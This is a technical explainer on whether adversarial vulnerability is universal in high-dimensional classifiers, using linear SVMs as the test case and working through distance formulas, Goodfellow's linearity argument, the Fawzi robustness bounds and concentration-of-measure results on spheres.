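# Whether every high-dimensional classifier, including the support vector machine, is open to adversarial attack

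## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into pandas and wombats, or emails into spam and ordinary mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is called a perturbation. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel an image it had labeled correctly.

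Researchers disagree about whether the weakness is specific to neural networks or comes with any method that learns from inputs with many features and comparatively few training examples. The support vector machine (SVM) is a useful test case because its mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand, and because its training rule keeps the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the training examples, which ought to make it more resistant to attack.

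### The dispute

In the comments on a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, one commenter proposed comparing possible successors to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) on a list of desirable properties, including resistance to adversarial examples. The commenter asked whether anyone had spent even five minutes working out how vulnerable gcForest would be. gcForest is a classifier that stacks layers of decision trees much as a deep network stacks layers of artificial neurons. The reply was that someone had, and that "deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples."

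The commenter was unconvinced, because a quick search had turned up no supporting paper, only a blog post. According to the post, the linearity of deep models was to blame, and nobody had yet confirmed by experiment that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were unsafe. The commenter also saw no flaw in a forest if it could be fooled only by altering an input until it really did look like a member of the other class.

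A user called catherio then answered with a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues on linear models and some facts about high-dimensional geometry. catherio believed that any model will be susceptible to small perturbations "so long as it makes any errors at all", provided that its inputs have many dimensions and that it consists mainly of linear parts, with a few nonlinear steps added. This claim covers a linear SVM, which is a single linear unit. It does not obviously cover gcForest, the subject of the original question, because its decision trees compare one feature at a time with a threshold. Another user, Wei Dai, provided evidence on trees in the comments on *Critch on career advice*, linking a paper that reports successful attacks on tree-based classifiers of handwritten digits.

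The same disagreement appeared on the data-science site KDnuggets. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow called it a common misconception that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods. In *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, Zachary Lipton argued that nearly all machine learning algorithms are susceptible, and gave the example of logistic regression, a linear method, with thousands of features.

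Some of these people were probably talking past one another. "Susceptible" can mean several things, and so can "any model".

### What counts as an adversarial example

The size of a perturbation depends on the measure, or norm, used. The two norms that matter most here are the L2 norm, which is the perturbation's straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change it makes to any single feature.

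Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, give a definition precise enough to argue with. Let g(x) be the true class of an input x, either +1 or −1, with a third value, 0, for inputs such as pure noise that belong to neither class. Let h be the trained classifier. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example to x, with perturbation size δ, if

- x′ lies within δ of x in the chosen norm;
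- x and x′ have the same true class, and that class is not 0;
- h classifies x correctly and x′ wrongly.

People tend to leave out the condition that the true class must stay the same. A perturbation that meets this condition is called label-preserving. If someone repaints a picture of a panda until it shows a wombat, a classifier that answers "wombat" is correct, and the change of answer should not count as a failure. The doubter on LessWrong made this point about forests.

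The function g must assign a class even to inputs that no camera would produce. In the textbook's illustration, someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The result is no longer strictly a photograph, but a person would still call it a panda, so its true class is still panda. Here the true class is whatever a human judge would say, which works well for pictures but much less well for a row of 900 laboratory measurements.

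*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) starts from a looser definition than the strict one. This definition, which it calls classical, counts any change of output within the permitted distance, even if the true class also changes. The paper then defines a stricter "strong" adversarial example, which also limits how far the input may move along the signal direction, the direction in which the two classes truly differ. The two definitions can give very different rates of vulnerability for the same classifier.

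The question concerns attacks on a classifier after training, not tampering with its training data. It is also about whether a harmful perturbation exists, which doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find it. Lipton's post points out that a spammer can see which emails Google's filter catches but is unlikely ever to get access to the filter's algorithm.

### The smallest change that flips a linear classifier

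A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses a class by the sign of the sum. This sum, called the score, is f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface called a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

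For such a classifier nobody has to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, since there is an exact formula. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r. To flip the answer, that change has to cancel the score. So the question is how much score a perturbation of a given size can buy, and the dual norm of the weights is exactly that quantity: *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it as the largest value of |w·r| over all r of size at most 1. A perturbation of size s can therefore shift the score by at most s times the dual norm, and some perturbation of that size achieves it. Hence

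smallest perturbation = |f(x)| ÷ (dual norm of w).

The L2 norm is its own dual. The dual of L-infinity is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the dual of L1 is L-infinity. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the formula for every norm in the family. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the result to Melachrinoudis (1997) and also gives the perturbation that attains the minimum. Against an L2 limit, the best attack moves perpendicular to the boundary, as *DeepFool* (2015) notes. Against an L-infinity limit, the best attack moves every feature by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

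Take a classifier with 900 features, perhaps the pixels of a 30-by-30 greyscale image running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the image in question has a score of 4.5. The L2 norm of the weights is √(900 × 0.01) = 3, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 4.5 ÷ 3 = 1.5. The L1 norm of the weights is 900 × 0.1 = 90, so the L-infinity distance is 4.5 ÷ 90 = 0.05. (At exactly these distances the score is zero, and a hair more flips it. The formula also assumes that every feature is free to move, which a pixel that is already black is not.)

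Because all the weights have the same size, the distances of 1.5 and 0.05 describe the same perturbation. It moves each of the 900 pixels by 0.05 in whichever direction hurts the classification, so its largest single change is 0.05 and its length is √900 × 0.05 = 1.5. That length is more than the whole range of any pixel, but each pixel changes by only a twentieth of its range, a slight change of shade. Turning just one pixel from black to white would shift the score by only 0.1. The factor of 30 between the two distances is the square root of the number of features, so it grows as features are added.

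The words "deliberately chosen" matter in the definition because random changes of the same size usually have much less effect. Suppose each of the 900 pixels moves by 0.05, but up or down at random. Their effects on the score, 0.005 each, mostly cancel, and the typical total is √900 × 0.005 = 0.15, a thirtieth of what the attacker needs. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports the same contrast in practical neural networks for images, where even large random noise did not trigger the instability that an attack exploits. Random noise is therefore a poor test of whether a classifier is vulnerable.

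Suppose a second classifier puts weights of size 1 on nine of the pixels, ignores the other 891, and also gives the image a score of 4.5.

| | 900 weights of size 0.1 | 9 weights of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the weights | 3 | 3 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| L1 distance (total change over all features) | 45 | 4.5 |

These two classifiers are equally robust under an L2 limit. Under an L-infinity limit, the classifier that spreads its weight is ten times as fragile as the other, but it is ten times as sturdy when the limit is on the total change over all pixels. The claim that a classifier is robust is therefore incomplete without a norm, and a comparison between an SVM and a neural network can favor either one depending on which norm the experimenter picked.

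Published constructions don't always use the minimum, either. Petersen and Zech's L-infinity example moves each feature by twice the smallest sufficient amount, which in the case above would be 0.1, and changes the score from 4.5 to −4.5. This proves that a small perturbation exists, but using its size to measure robustness would overstate robustness by a factor of two.

A classifier can have a short distance to its boundary and still have no adversarial examples. Suppose a hyperplane also divides the true classes, and the classifier has found exactly that hyperplane. Every perturbation that flips its answer then also flips the true class, however small the distance given by the formula, and the short distance shows only that the classes are close together. Petersen and Zech work out when the shortest attack preserves the true class. The attack crosses the classifier's boundary along its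 perpendicular, which moves the input towards the true boundary by the length of the step multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries' perpendiculars. The true class stays the same if that product is less than the input's distance from the true boundary.

Suppose the attack in the example, which moves the image an L2 distance of 1.5 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, starts 1.2 from the true boundary. If the two boundaries are parallel, the attack crosses the true one first, and the result is not an adversarial example. If their perpendiculars are 60 degrees apart, the attack covers only 0.75 of the 1.2, so the true class is unchanged and the classifier's new label is wrong. Adversarial examples for linear classifiers can therefore come from a boundary that is too close to the inputs or from one that is tilted relative to the true boundary.

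### Margins, kernels and the amount of data

An example's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, measured in a chosen norm. A basic linear SVM picks, among the hyperplanes that separate the training examples correctly, the one whose nearest training example is furthest away. For linear classifiers, this is the same as choosing the hyperplane whose classification of the training examples is most robust to attack. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* sets out this equivalence for any norm, building on earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues.

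An SVM may be fragile, even though it seems the method least likely to be. The standard SVM maximises the L2 margin, and the table shows that this margin can be a poor guide to robustness against L-infinity attacks. The guarantee also covers only the training examples, not new inputs. It means that no other separating hyperplane is further from the nearest training examples, but all of them may still be close to the boundary.

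Many SVMs are nonlinear in the features an attacker can change. These SVMs use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, to act as linear classifiers on a larger set of derived features without computing those features. For example, with two raw features, the kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)² equals the dot product of x and z after each is converted to three derived features, which for x are x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². A flat boundary in those three dimensions is a curve in the original two. The raw features make up the input space, and the derived features make up the feature space, which has infinitely many dimensions for some kernels.

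The distance formula holds exactly in feature space, where the boundary is flat, but the attacker moves in input space, where the guaranteed safe distance can be much shorter. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), two inputs at L2 distance s in input space lie √(2 − 2·exp(−γs²)) apart in feature space. An input with a feature-space margin of 0.5 is therefore safe from any perturbation shorter than about 0.37 if γ is 1, but only from those shorter than about 0.037 if γ is 100. The real distance to the boundary may be longer, since most points in feature space correspond to no input. Nobody has a closed formula for it in general, so experimenters approximate it. *DeepFool* treats a curved boundary as flat near the current point, takes the step given by the linear formula, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. A perturbation found this way proves that the classifier is vulnerable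 at that distance, but failure to find one is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

The last term is the ratio n/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions of the input space. For 900-pixel images, 450 training examples give a ratio of 0.5 and 90,000 give a ratio of 100. Training data are sparse when the ratio is small. If d instead counted the dimensions of a kernel SVM's feature space, an infinite feature space would make the ratio zero for any amount of data.

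### Four claims that go by one name

When someone says that adversarial vulnerability is a general property of high-dimensional classifiers, they may be making any of four claims.

The claim that every classifier is vulnerable to adversarial attack is false if taken literally. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* comes closest to this wording when it suggests that susceptibility may be "a fundamental feature of classifiers working with high dimensional input data". But a classifier that gives every input the same answer is useless, and no perturbation can change its output. Petersen and Zech give a less trivial counterexample, in which a classifier always picks the likelier class and the data cover every meaningful input. That classifier agrees with the truth on all of those inputs, so it has no adversarial examples. Anybody defending the claim therefore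 has to say how accurate the classifier is and what sort of data it faces, and most of the argument is then about those conditions.

**Every classifier that makes some errors is vulnerable.** This is close to catherio's position. The main evidence is *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), which catherio cited under an earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. It reports on models trained on artificial data lying on high-dimensional spheres. Most random inputs were classified correctly but were close to a misclassified input, even when a model's test error was below one in ten million.

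The doubter on LessWrong replied by comparing the inputs to a white sheet and the errors to red polka dots. Many tiny dots leave every white point near some red, while a few large dots with the same total area do not. The commenter allowed that this picture might mislead in high dimensions, which is a question about geometry. Still, the existence of errors can't be enough to ensure that correctly classified inputs have errors nearby. They have none nearby if the classifier gets one cluster of inputs entirely wrong and that cluster is far from all the rest, with nothing but nonsense in between.

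A classifier can be open to adversarial attack even if it makes no errors on the data. Petersen and Zech describe an example in which all the data lie on a single line. The classifier's boundary is badly tilted relative to the true one but crosses the line at the right place, so it classifies every data point correctly. With a strong enough tilt, though, a point at distance 1 from the true boundary can be within about 0.11 of the classifier's boundary, in a direction that hardly affects the true class.

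**Every method trained on sparse data is vulnerable.** On this reading, vulnerability comes from what the training examples leave undetermined, so it should fade as n/d grows. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* gives a small-scale example in which an SVM or a logistic regression tilts its boundary sharply to fit one noisy training point and becomes vulnerable as a result. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits how closely the classifier can fit such points. In the SVM experiments of *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016), the level of that penalty controlled how strong the adversarial examples were, which suggests that "every method" is too broad.

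**Are all linear classifiers vulnerable?** *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the Goodfellow paper that catherio cited, lists softmax regression, a linear method for several classes, among the models known to be susceptible. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that if the averages of the two classes are close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate must have a small average distance to its boundary. If the averages are far apart, a linear classifier that is both accurate and robust probably exists. The result counts every change in the classifier's answer, even when the correct answer has changed too. When the averages are close, it would therefore rate even a perfect classifier as vulnerable if the classes nearly touch.

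A linear SVM trained on a few hundred images, with a test error of a few per cent, falls under all four claims, so a successful attack on it gives each claim some support without showing which is right. Cases where the claims make different predictions are more useful. If the same SVM is trained on a hundred times as many examples, the claim about sparse data no longer predicts that it is vulnerable, but the claim about linear classifiers still does.

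## The argument that linear scoring adds up many small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a simple linear classifier can have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough features. A linear SVM would then be one of the simplest classifiers with this weakness. On this view, neural networks have it too because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When adversarial examples were first found in neural networks, some researchers had suspected instead that the networks were too nonlinear or had fitted their training data too closely.

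### How small changes add up

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that, where the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its answer because of differences too small for the camera or file format to record, but a linear classifier can.

Let ε be the most that an attacker may change any one feature. Under this L-infinity limit, the best attack moves every feature by the full ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Each feature then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total change in the score is

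ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …) = ε × m × d,

where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of features. The limit ε stays the same however many features there are, but the change in the score grows in proportion to d, provided that the average weight doesn't shrink.

Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.1 and ε is 1/255. With 900 features, the attacker can move the score by about 0.35. A 224 by 224 color image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 features, so the same change to each value, which is barely large enough to record, moves the score by about 59. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* objected that the score of the unchanged image can also grow with the number of features, so the larger classifier is not necessarily weaker.

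Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. A linear classifier responds to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, so a pattern that lines up perfectly can outweigh the picture's visible content even if the pattern is much fainter.

### Tests on handwritten digits

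"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This gives the exact worst perturbation of that size for a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation for a neural network, because the direction that increases the error can change as the pixels move.

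With ε at 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier, which computes a linear score for each possible digit and picks the highest, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%. The maxout network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier.

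The clearest example is a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s, which misclassified 1.6% of the unchanged digits and 99% of the attacked ones. The attack is exact for this model, so the model's robust accuracy at this perturbation limit was about 1%. The perturbation is the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a person would not readily relate this pattern to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

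A change of 0.25 is about 64 times 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, so these results don't demonstrate the original argument about changes too small to record. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the larger limit on the grounds that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the L-infinity norm. Moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 7. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* recounts a 2015 talk in which Goodfellow noted that an L2 limit of 3.96 is already large enough to include both a natural 3 and a natural 7. The attack therefore moves an image farther, in L2 terms, than the distance between some real digits of different classes. The digit stays legible because the change is spread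 thinly over the whole image.

For their demonstration at the level of recording precision, they instead used GoogLeNet, a neural network for image recognition. They changed each pixel of an image by 0.007, and GoogLeNet classified the image differently. That change matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

### Why deep networks could do better

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that critics were wrong to consider deep networks more vulnerable than linear classifiers. A linear classifier's score has the same slope everywhere, so if it were flat around one training example, every input would get the same score. A network with at least one hidden layer can keep its score constant near each training example and still give different examples different scores, if the layer is large enough, because such networks can approximate practically any function. The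 theorem behind this does not guarantee that training will find the robust function, and ordinary training does not select for robustness.

They then trained a maxout network on attacked digits as well as clean ones, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This supports the claim that networks can be made more resistant to attack. However, they tested the network with the same one-step attack they used in training, so the result may overstate its resistance, and a stronger attack could cause more errors.

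However, a score can slope everywhere without making the label fragile. If a training set has one example of each class, any classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere on the line between them, so it can't protect both against changes larger than half the distance between them. A hyperplane halfway between the two reaches that limit, even though its score is flat nowhere. The constant slope does harm when a robust boundary would have to bend, for instance because one class surrounds the other, so whether linear models are worse depends on how the classes are arranged.

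### What random weights predict

The argument has another version, which uses the L2 norm and makes no assumption about the size of the weights. Suppose the weight vector w points in a random direction and the constant b is zero. Turn the coordinate axes until the input x lies along the first one. The score is then the length of x times the first coordinate of w. The squares of w's d coordinates add up to its squared length, and in a random direction no coordinate has a larger expected share than any other, so the first coordinate typically has size ‖w‖/√d. This gives

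typical score = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ ÷ √d.

Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives an L2 distance to the boundary of about ‖x‖/√d. For the 224-by-224 color image, √d is 388, so a change of 0.26% of ‖x‖ is typically enough to flip the label. For a 900-pixel image, the figure is 3.3%.

Petersen and Zech show that random weights also make the L-infinity distance small in high dimensions. If the color image has pixel values of about 0.5, the distance is roughly 0.0016, less than half of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit file can record. An attacker who had to save the result in that format could flip the label by changing only some of the values by one step.

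Networks with random weights can behave the same way. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a fixed number of layers, none of them too narrow, they proved that a change of the order of 1/√d of the input's length very probably flips the sign of the output. This happens because such a network is locally very close to a random linear function. For networks with two layers, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, is enough. Depth eventually removes the effect, but only because a sufficiently deep random network gives almost the same output for every input, as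 Bartlett and colleagues also proved.

A classifier with random weights does no better than guessing, so nobody would deploy one. Training turns the weights towards directions in which the classes differ, which can raise the score far above its random level. If w pointed along x, the distance to the boundary would be the length of x, which is √d times the random value. Training also affects whether a change in the classifier's label is an error. Random weights in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to the true signal direction, so a short step along them barely approaches the true boundary and nearly always preserves the true class. The attacker loses this advantage when the weights line up with the true direction, by a condition on margins and angles that Petersen and Zech prove.

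*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* reports results for trained linear SVMs on images scaled to length 1. An SVM that separated handwritten 4s from 5s changed its answer after an average perturbation of 0.08, compared with 0.036 from the random-weights formula. For small color photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the average was 0.04, compared with 0.018 from the formula. Training made these classifiers a little more than twice as robust as random ones. That gain is small compared with the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

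The explanation is less well supported for trained deep networks. Goodfellow's argument assumes that a network stays linear near an input, but a network of rectified linear units consists of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that the adversarial image lay many pieces away from the original, and that the direction of the fast gradient sign attack crossed more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that the assumption is false. That may be too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this happens in random networks, but left open whether it remains true after training. A linear SVM has only one piece, so this objection does not apply to it.

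### A perfect classifier that depends on brightness

A classifier with random weights has learned nothing. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard constructed a linear classifier that makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs but can still be fooled by small adversarial perturbations.

Every image in the example shows one straight line on a plain background, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Line pixels start with the value 1 and background pixels with 0. The classes also have a second, much fainter difference, because every pixel of a vertical-line image is brighter than its starting value by a small amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a.

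For images of 30 by 30 pixels, with a equal to 1/300, the classifier adds up all 900 pixel values, divides by 30 and subtracts 1. In a vertical-line image, the line contributes 30 to the sum and the extra brightness contributes 3, so the score is 33/30 − 1 = 0.1. In a horizontal-line image, the sum is 27 and the score is −0.1. The classifier labels every image correctly without using the direction of the line.

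The classifier's weights are all 1/30, so their L2 norm is 1 and every image lies 0.1 from the boundary. An attacker can move a vertical-line image to the boundary by darkening each pixel by 1/300, which is less than an 8-bit file can record. Turning the image into one with a horizontal line would take a change of length 7.6. Anyone who judges by the line would say that the attacked image still belongs to its old class. But the training labels don't determine whether brightness or orientation defines the class, because both predict the labels perfectly.

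A linear classifier can separate the two classes only by their difference in brightness, not by the orientation of the lines. Each pixel belongs to exactly one of the 30 possible vertical lines and exactly one of the 30 horizontal lines, so if the two classes were equally bright, their average images would be identical. The average score of a class is the score of its average image. Any linear rule would therefore give both classes the same average score, and it could not put all of one class above zero and all of the other below.

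### The limit set by the class averages

Fawzi and colleagues turned this reasoning into an upper bound on robustness. If a linear classifier makes no errors and the classes are equally common, the distance formula makes the average distance to the boundary half the difference between the two classes' average scores, divided by ‖w‖. That difference is the dot product of w with the vector from one class average to the other, and a dot product can't exceed the product of the lengths. Hence

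average L2 distance to the boundary ≤ ½ × distance between the class averages.

This bound doesn't depend on the training method, so it holds whichever algorithm is used. It also limits the margin of a linear SVM that separates its training data, because the margin is the smallest distance from the boundary to a training example, which can't exceed the average distance. In the line example, the class averages are 0.2 apart, so the limit is 0.1. The brightness rule places every image exactly 0.1 from the boundary. A basic linear SVM trained on all 60 images would therefore learn the brightness rule, because it has the widest possible margin.

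Classifiers that make errors get a looser limit. If the classes are equally common and the constant b is zero, the bound becomes

½ × distance between the class averages + 2 × M × R,

where M is the greatest length of an input and R is the error rate. The extra term matters in practice. For the airplane and automobile photographs, half the distance between the averages was 0.06, and the SVM's measured robustness of 0.04 fits under it. But that SVM misclassified 14.5% of its training images, which adds 0.29 to the limit and brings it to 0.35, almost as far as the nearest image of the other class. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a linear classifier with so many errors had to be fragile. The measurement shows that this one was.

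A linear classifier could be robust if the class averages were far apart, but Fawzi and colleagues thought that in many interesting problems they are close together. Objects in photographs vary so much in position and shape that the average image of a class has few distinctive features.

### Why ordinary noise tests miss the weakness

A developer may test a classifier's stability by adding random noise to the inputs and counting the errors. For linear classifiers this test can be badly misleading. Fawzi and colleagues calculated how long a random perturbation must be before 1% of random directions change the answer. This length is at least about 0.31 × √d times the distance to the boundary, and it cannot grow faster than √d. In the line example with 2,500 pixels, the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as long as the perturbation an attacker needs.

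Only the component of the noise along w affects the score. A random perturbation of length s in d dimensions typically has a component of only about s/√d in that direction, whereas an attacker can align the whole perturbation with w.

For the SVM that separates 4s from 5s, images lie an average distance of 0.08 from the boundary. If a tester added random noise of length 0.5, half the length of the image, to an image at that distance, fewer than one noisy copy in 200,000 would cross the boundary. A tester who tried a thousand copies would almost certainly see no errors. On average, the noise had to reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of random directions changed the SVM's answer. For the airplane and automobile SVM, the average was 0.94, more than twenty times the length of the chosen perturbation.

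Noise tests can even suggest that a classifier has become harder to attack when it hasn't. In the line example, Fawzi and colleagues reduced the brightness difference as the images grew, so that the distance to the boundary stayed at 0.1. Tolerance of random noise still rose with every increase in the number of pixels.

The √d gap applies to noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. With noise that changes each pixel independently, the gap depends on how the classifier spreads its weight. It is a factor of 30 for the classifier with 900 equal weights, but only 3 for the one that puts all its weight on nine pixels, so a noise test has a fair chance of revealing the problem in the second classifier. This is why *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* assumes a random weight vector when it proves its version of the √d result, since a random vector is very unlikely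 to be so concentrated.

An attacker limited to certain directions can still do much better than random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen set of m dimensions. The necessary perturbation is then about √(d/m) times the minimum. For the 224-by-224 color image, random noise has to be about 388 times the minimum length, but an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs only about 10 times the minimum. The paper extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat, and its predictions closely matched measurements on several deep networks.

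Training on noisy inputs is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked maxout networks trained to classify digits, and the error rate was 89.4% when the networks were trained without noise. It was 86.2% when they randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel during training, and 90.4% when they drew each pixel's change uniformly from the range between −ε and ε.

### Too little flexibility for the task

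Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to linearity. Fawzi and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. A linear classifier may be flexible enough for one problem but not for another.

They supported this with a second classifier for the line images, reduced to 2 by 2 pixels. It multiplies neighbouring pixels in pairs, adds the products of vertical pairs and subtracts those of horizontal pairs. The score is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, whatever the brightness difference. The smallest perturbation that brings an image to this classifier's boundary has length 0.71, and the resulting image is halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line. With a brightness difference of 0.05, the linear rule fails at a perturbation of length 0.1. The kernel (x·z)² supplies these pixel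 products as derived features, so an SVM with that kernel could represent the more robust rule.

The theory behind the conclusion gives only upper bounds on robustness. Fawzi and colleagues also proved an upper bound for quadratic classifiers, and on many problems it is much higher than the bound for linear ones. A higher bound allows for a robust classifier but doesn't show that training will find it, and they note that a particular quadratic classifier may be less robust than a particular linear one.

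Fawzi and colleagues' experiments with neural networks partly supported the idea that classifiers are fragile because they are too inflexible. Among networks trained to about the same error rate on small color photographs, those with two hidden layers were much more robust than those with one. A third layer added little, and widening a one-layer network had almost no effect. They also tested VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are much deeper networks trained on large photographs. Perturbations of about 0.3% of the image's length changed the output of both, close to the 0.26% that the random-weights formula gives for a linear classifier on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Both networks are far more flexible than any linear SVM, so too little flexibility can't easily explain their fragility. Fawzi and colleagues suggested that training methods designed for robustness might get closer to what flexible classifiers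 can achieve.

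## The argument that high-dimensional geometry leaves no safe classifier

The argument from linear scoring applies to classifiers that are linear or nearly so. The argument from geometry is broader because it doesn't depend on the learning method. In a space with many dimensions, data can be spread out in such a way that if a classifier gets even a small share of them wrong, almost every input must lie close to one of those errors. A wide margin or a better network design would then help only if it removed nearly all the errors.

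### Why no error is remote on a high-dimensional sphere

The argument rests on concentration of measure, the tendency of nearly all points in many high-dimensional distributions to lie close to any set that contains a sizable fraction of them. The simplest case is the surface of a sphere. If a point is chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each coordinate typically has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.033 for 900 dimensions. If we call the first coordinate the height and the points at height zero the equator, about 95% of the surface in 900 dimensions has a height within 0.067 of the equator, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the same band would hold less than 7% of the surface.

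The northern half of the sphere, together with everything within 0.1 of it, therefore makes up about 99.9% of the surface. The same is true of any other set that covers half the sphere, whatever its shape.

Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the surface wrong. By the isoperimetric inequality, a round cap has the smallest neighbourhood of any set with the same area, where the neighbourhood is all the points within a given distance of the set. The neighbourhood of the errors is therefore at least as large as that of a cap covering 1% of the surface, whether the errors are scattered or bunched together.

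Heights above the equator follow a nearly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/30, so a cap of errors that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of 2.33/30, or 0.078. Widening the cap by 0.078 brings its edge to the equator, so half of all points lie within 0.078 of an error. Widening it by another 0.078 leaves only 1% of the surface outside, so 99% of points lie within about 0.16 of an error. On a globe, by contrast, the edge of a 1% cap is 1.37 from the equator.

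Robustness improves very slowly with accuracy. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance within which half the points have an error only doubles, from 0.078 to 0.16. To raise that distance to 0.2, the error rate must fall to about one in a billion.

This answers part of the polka-dot objection from LessWrong, that a few large dots of error can leave most points far from any error. The cap is the largest single dot that the error rate allows, and half the surface of the 900-dimensional sphere lies within a distance of 0.078 from it.

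### Errors on two concentric spheres

Justin Gilmer and colleagues built a classification task from this geometry in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input has 500 features and lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the input is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors when they tested it on 10 million points from each sphere.

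They then searched for errors with an attack that follows the gradient but keeps the length of the input fixed, so the input stays on its sphere. The true class can't change, so any error found this way is an adversarial example in the strict sense. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

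Their theorem covers any classifier for this task. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, with p at least one half, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p below it. For 99% accuracy that number is 2.33, as in the example of the cap. Ten million correct answers make an error rate above about 3 in 10 million unlikely, and at that rate the formula gives 0.22. The network may have been more accurate still, in which case its errors were closer than the theorem requires.

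Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 models of three designs, the largest an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows. The designs differed greatly, so this is good evidence that geometry set the distance on this task.

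The simplest design, which they called the quadratic network, shows how a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still have errors near every point. It rotates the input, squares the resulting coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀, and labels the point as outer if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

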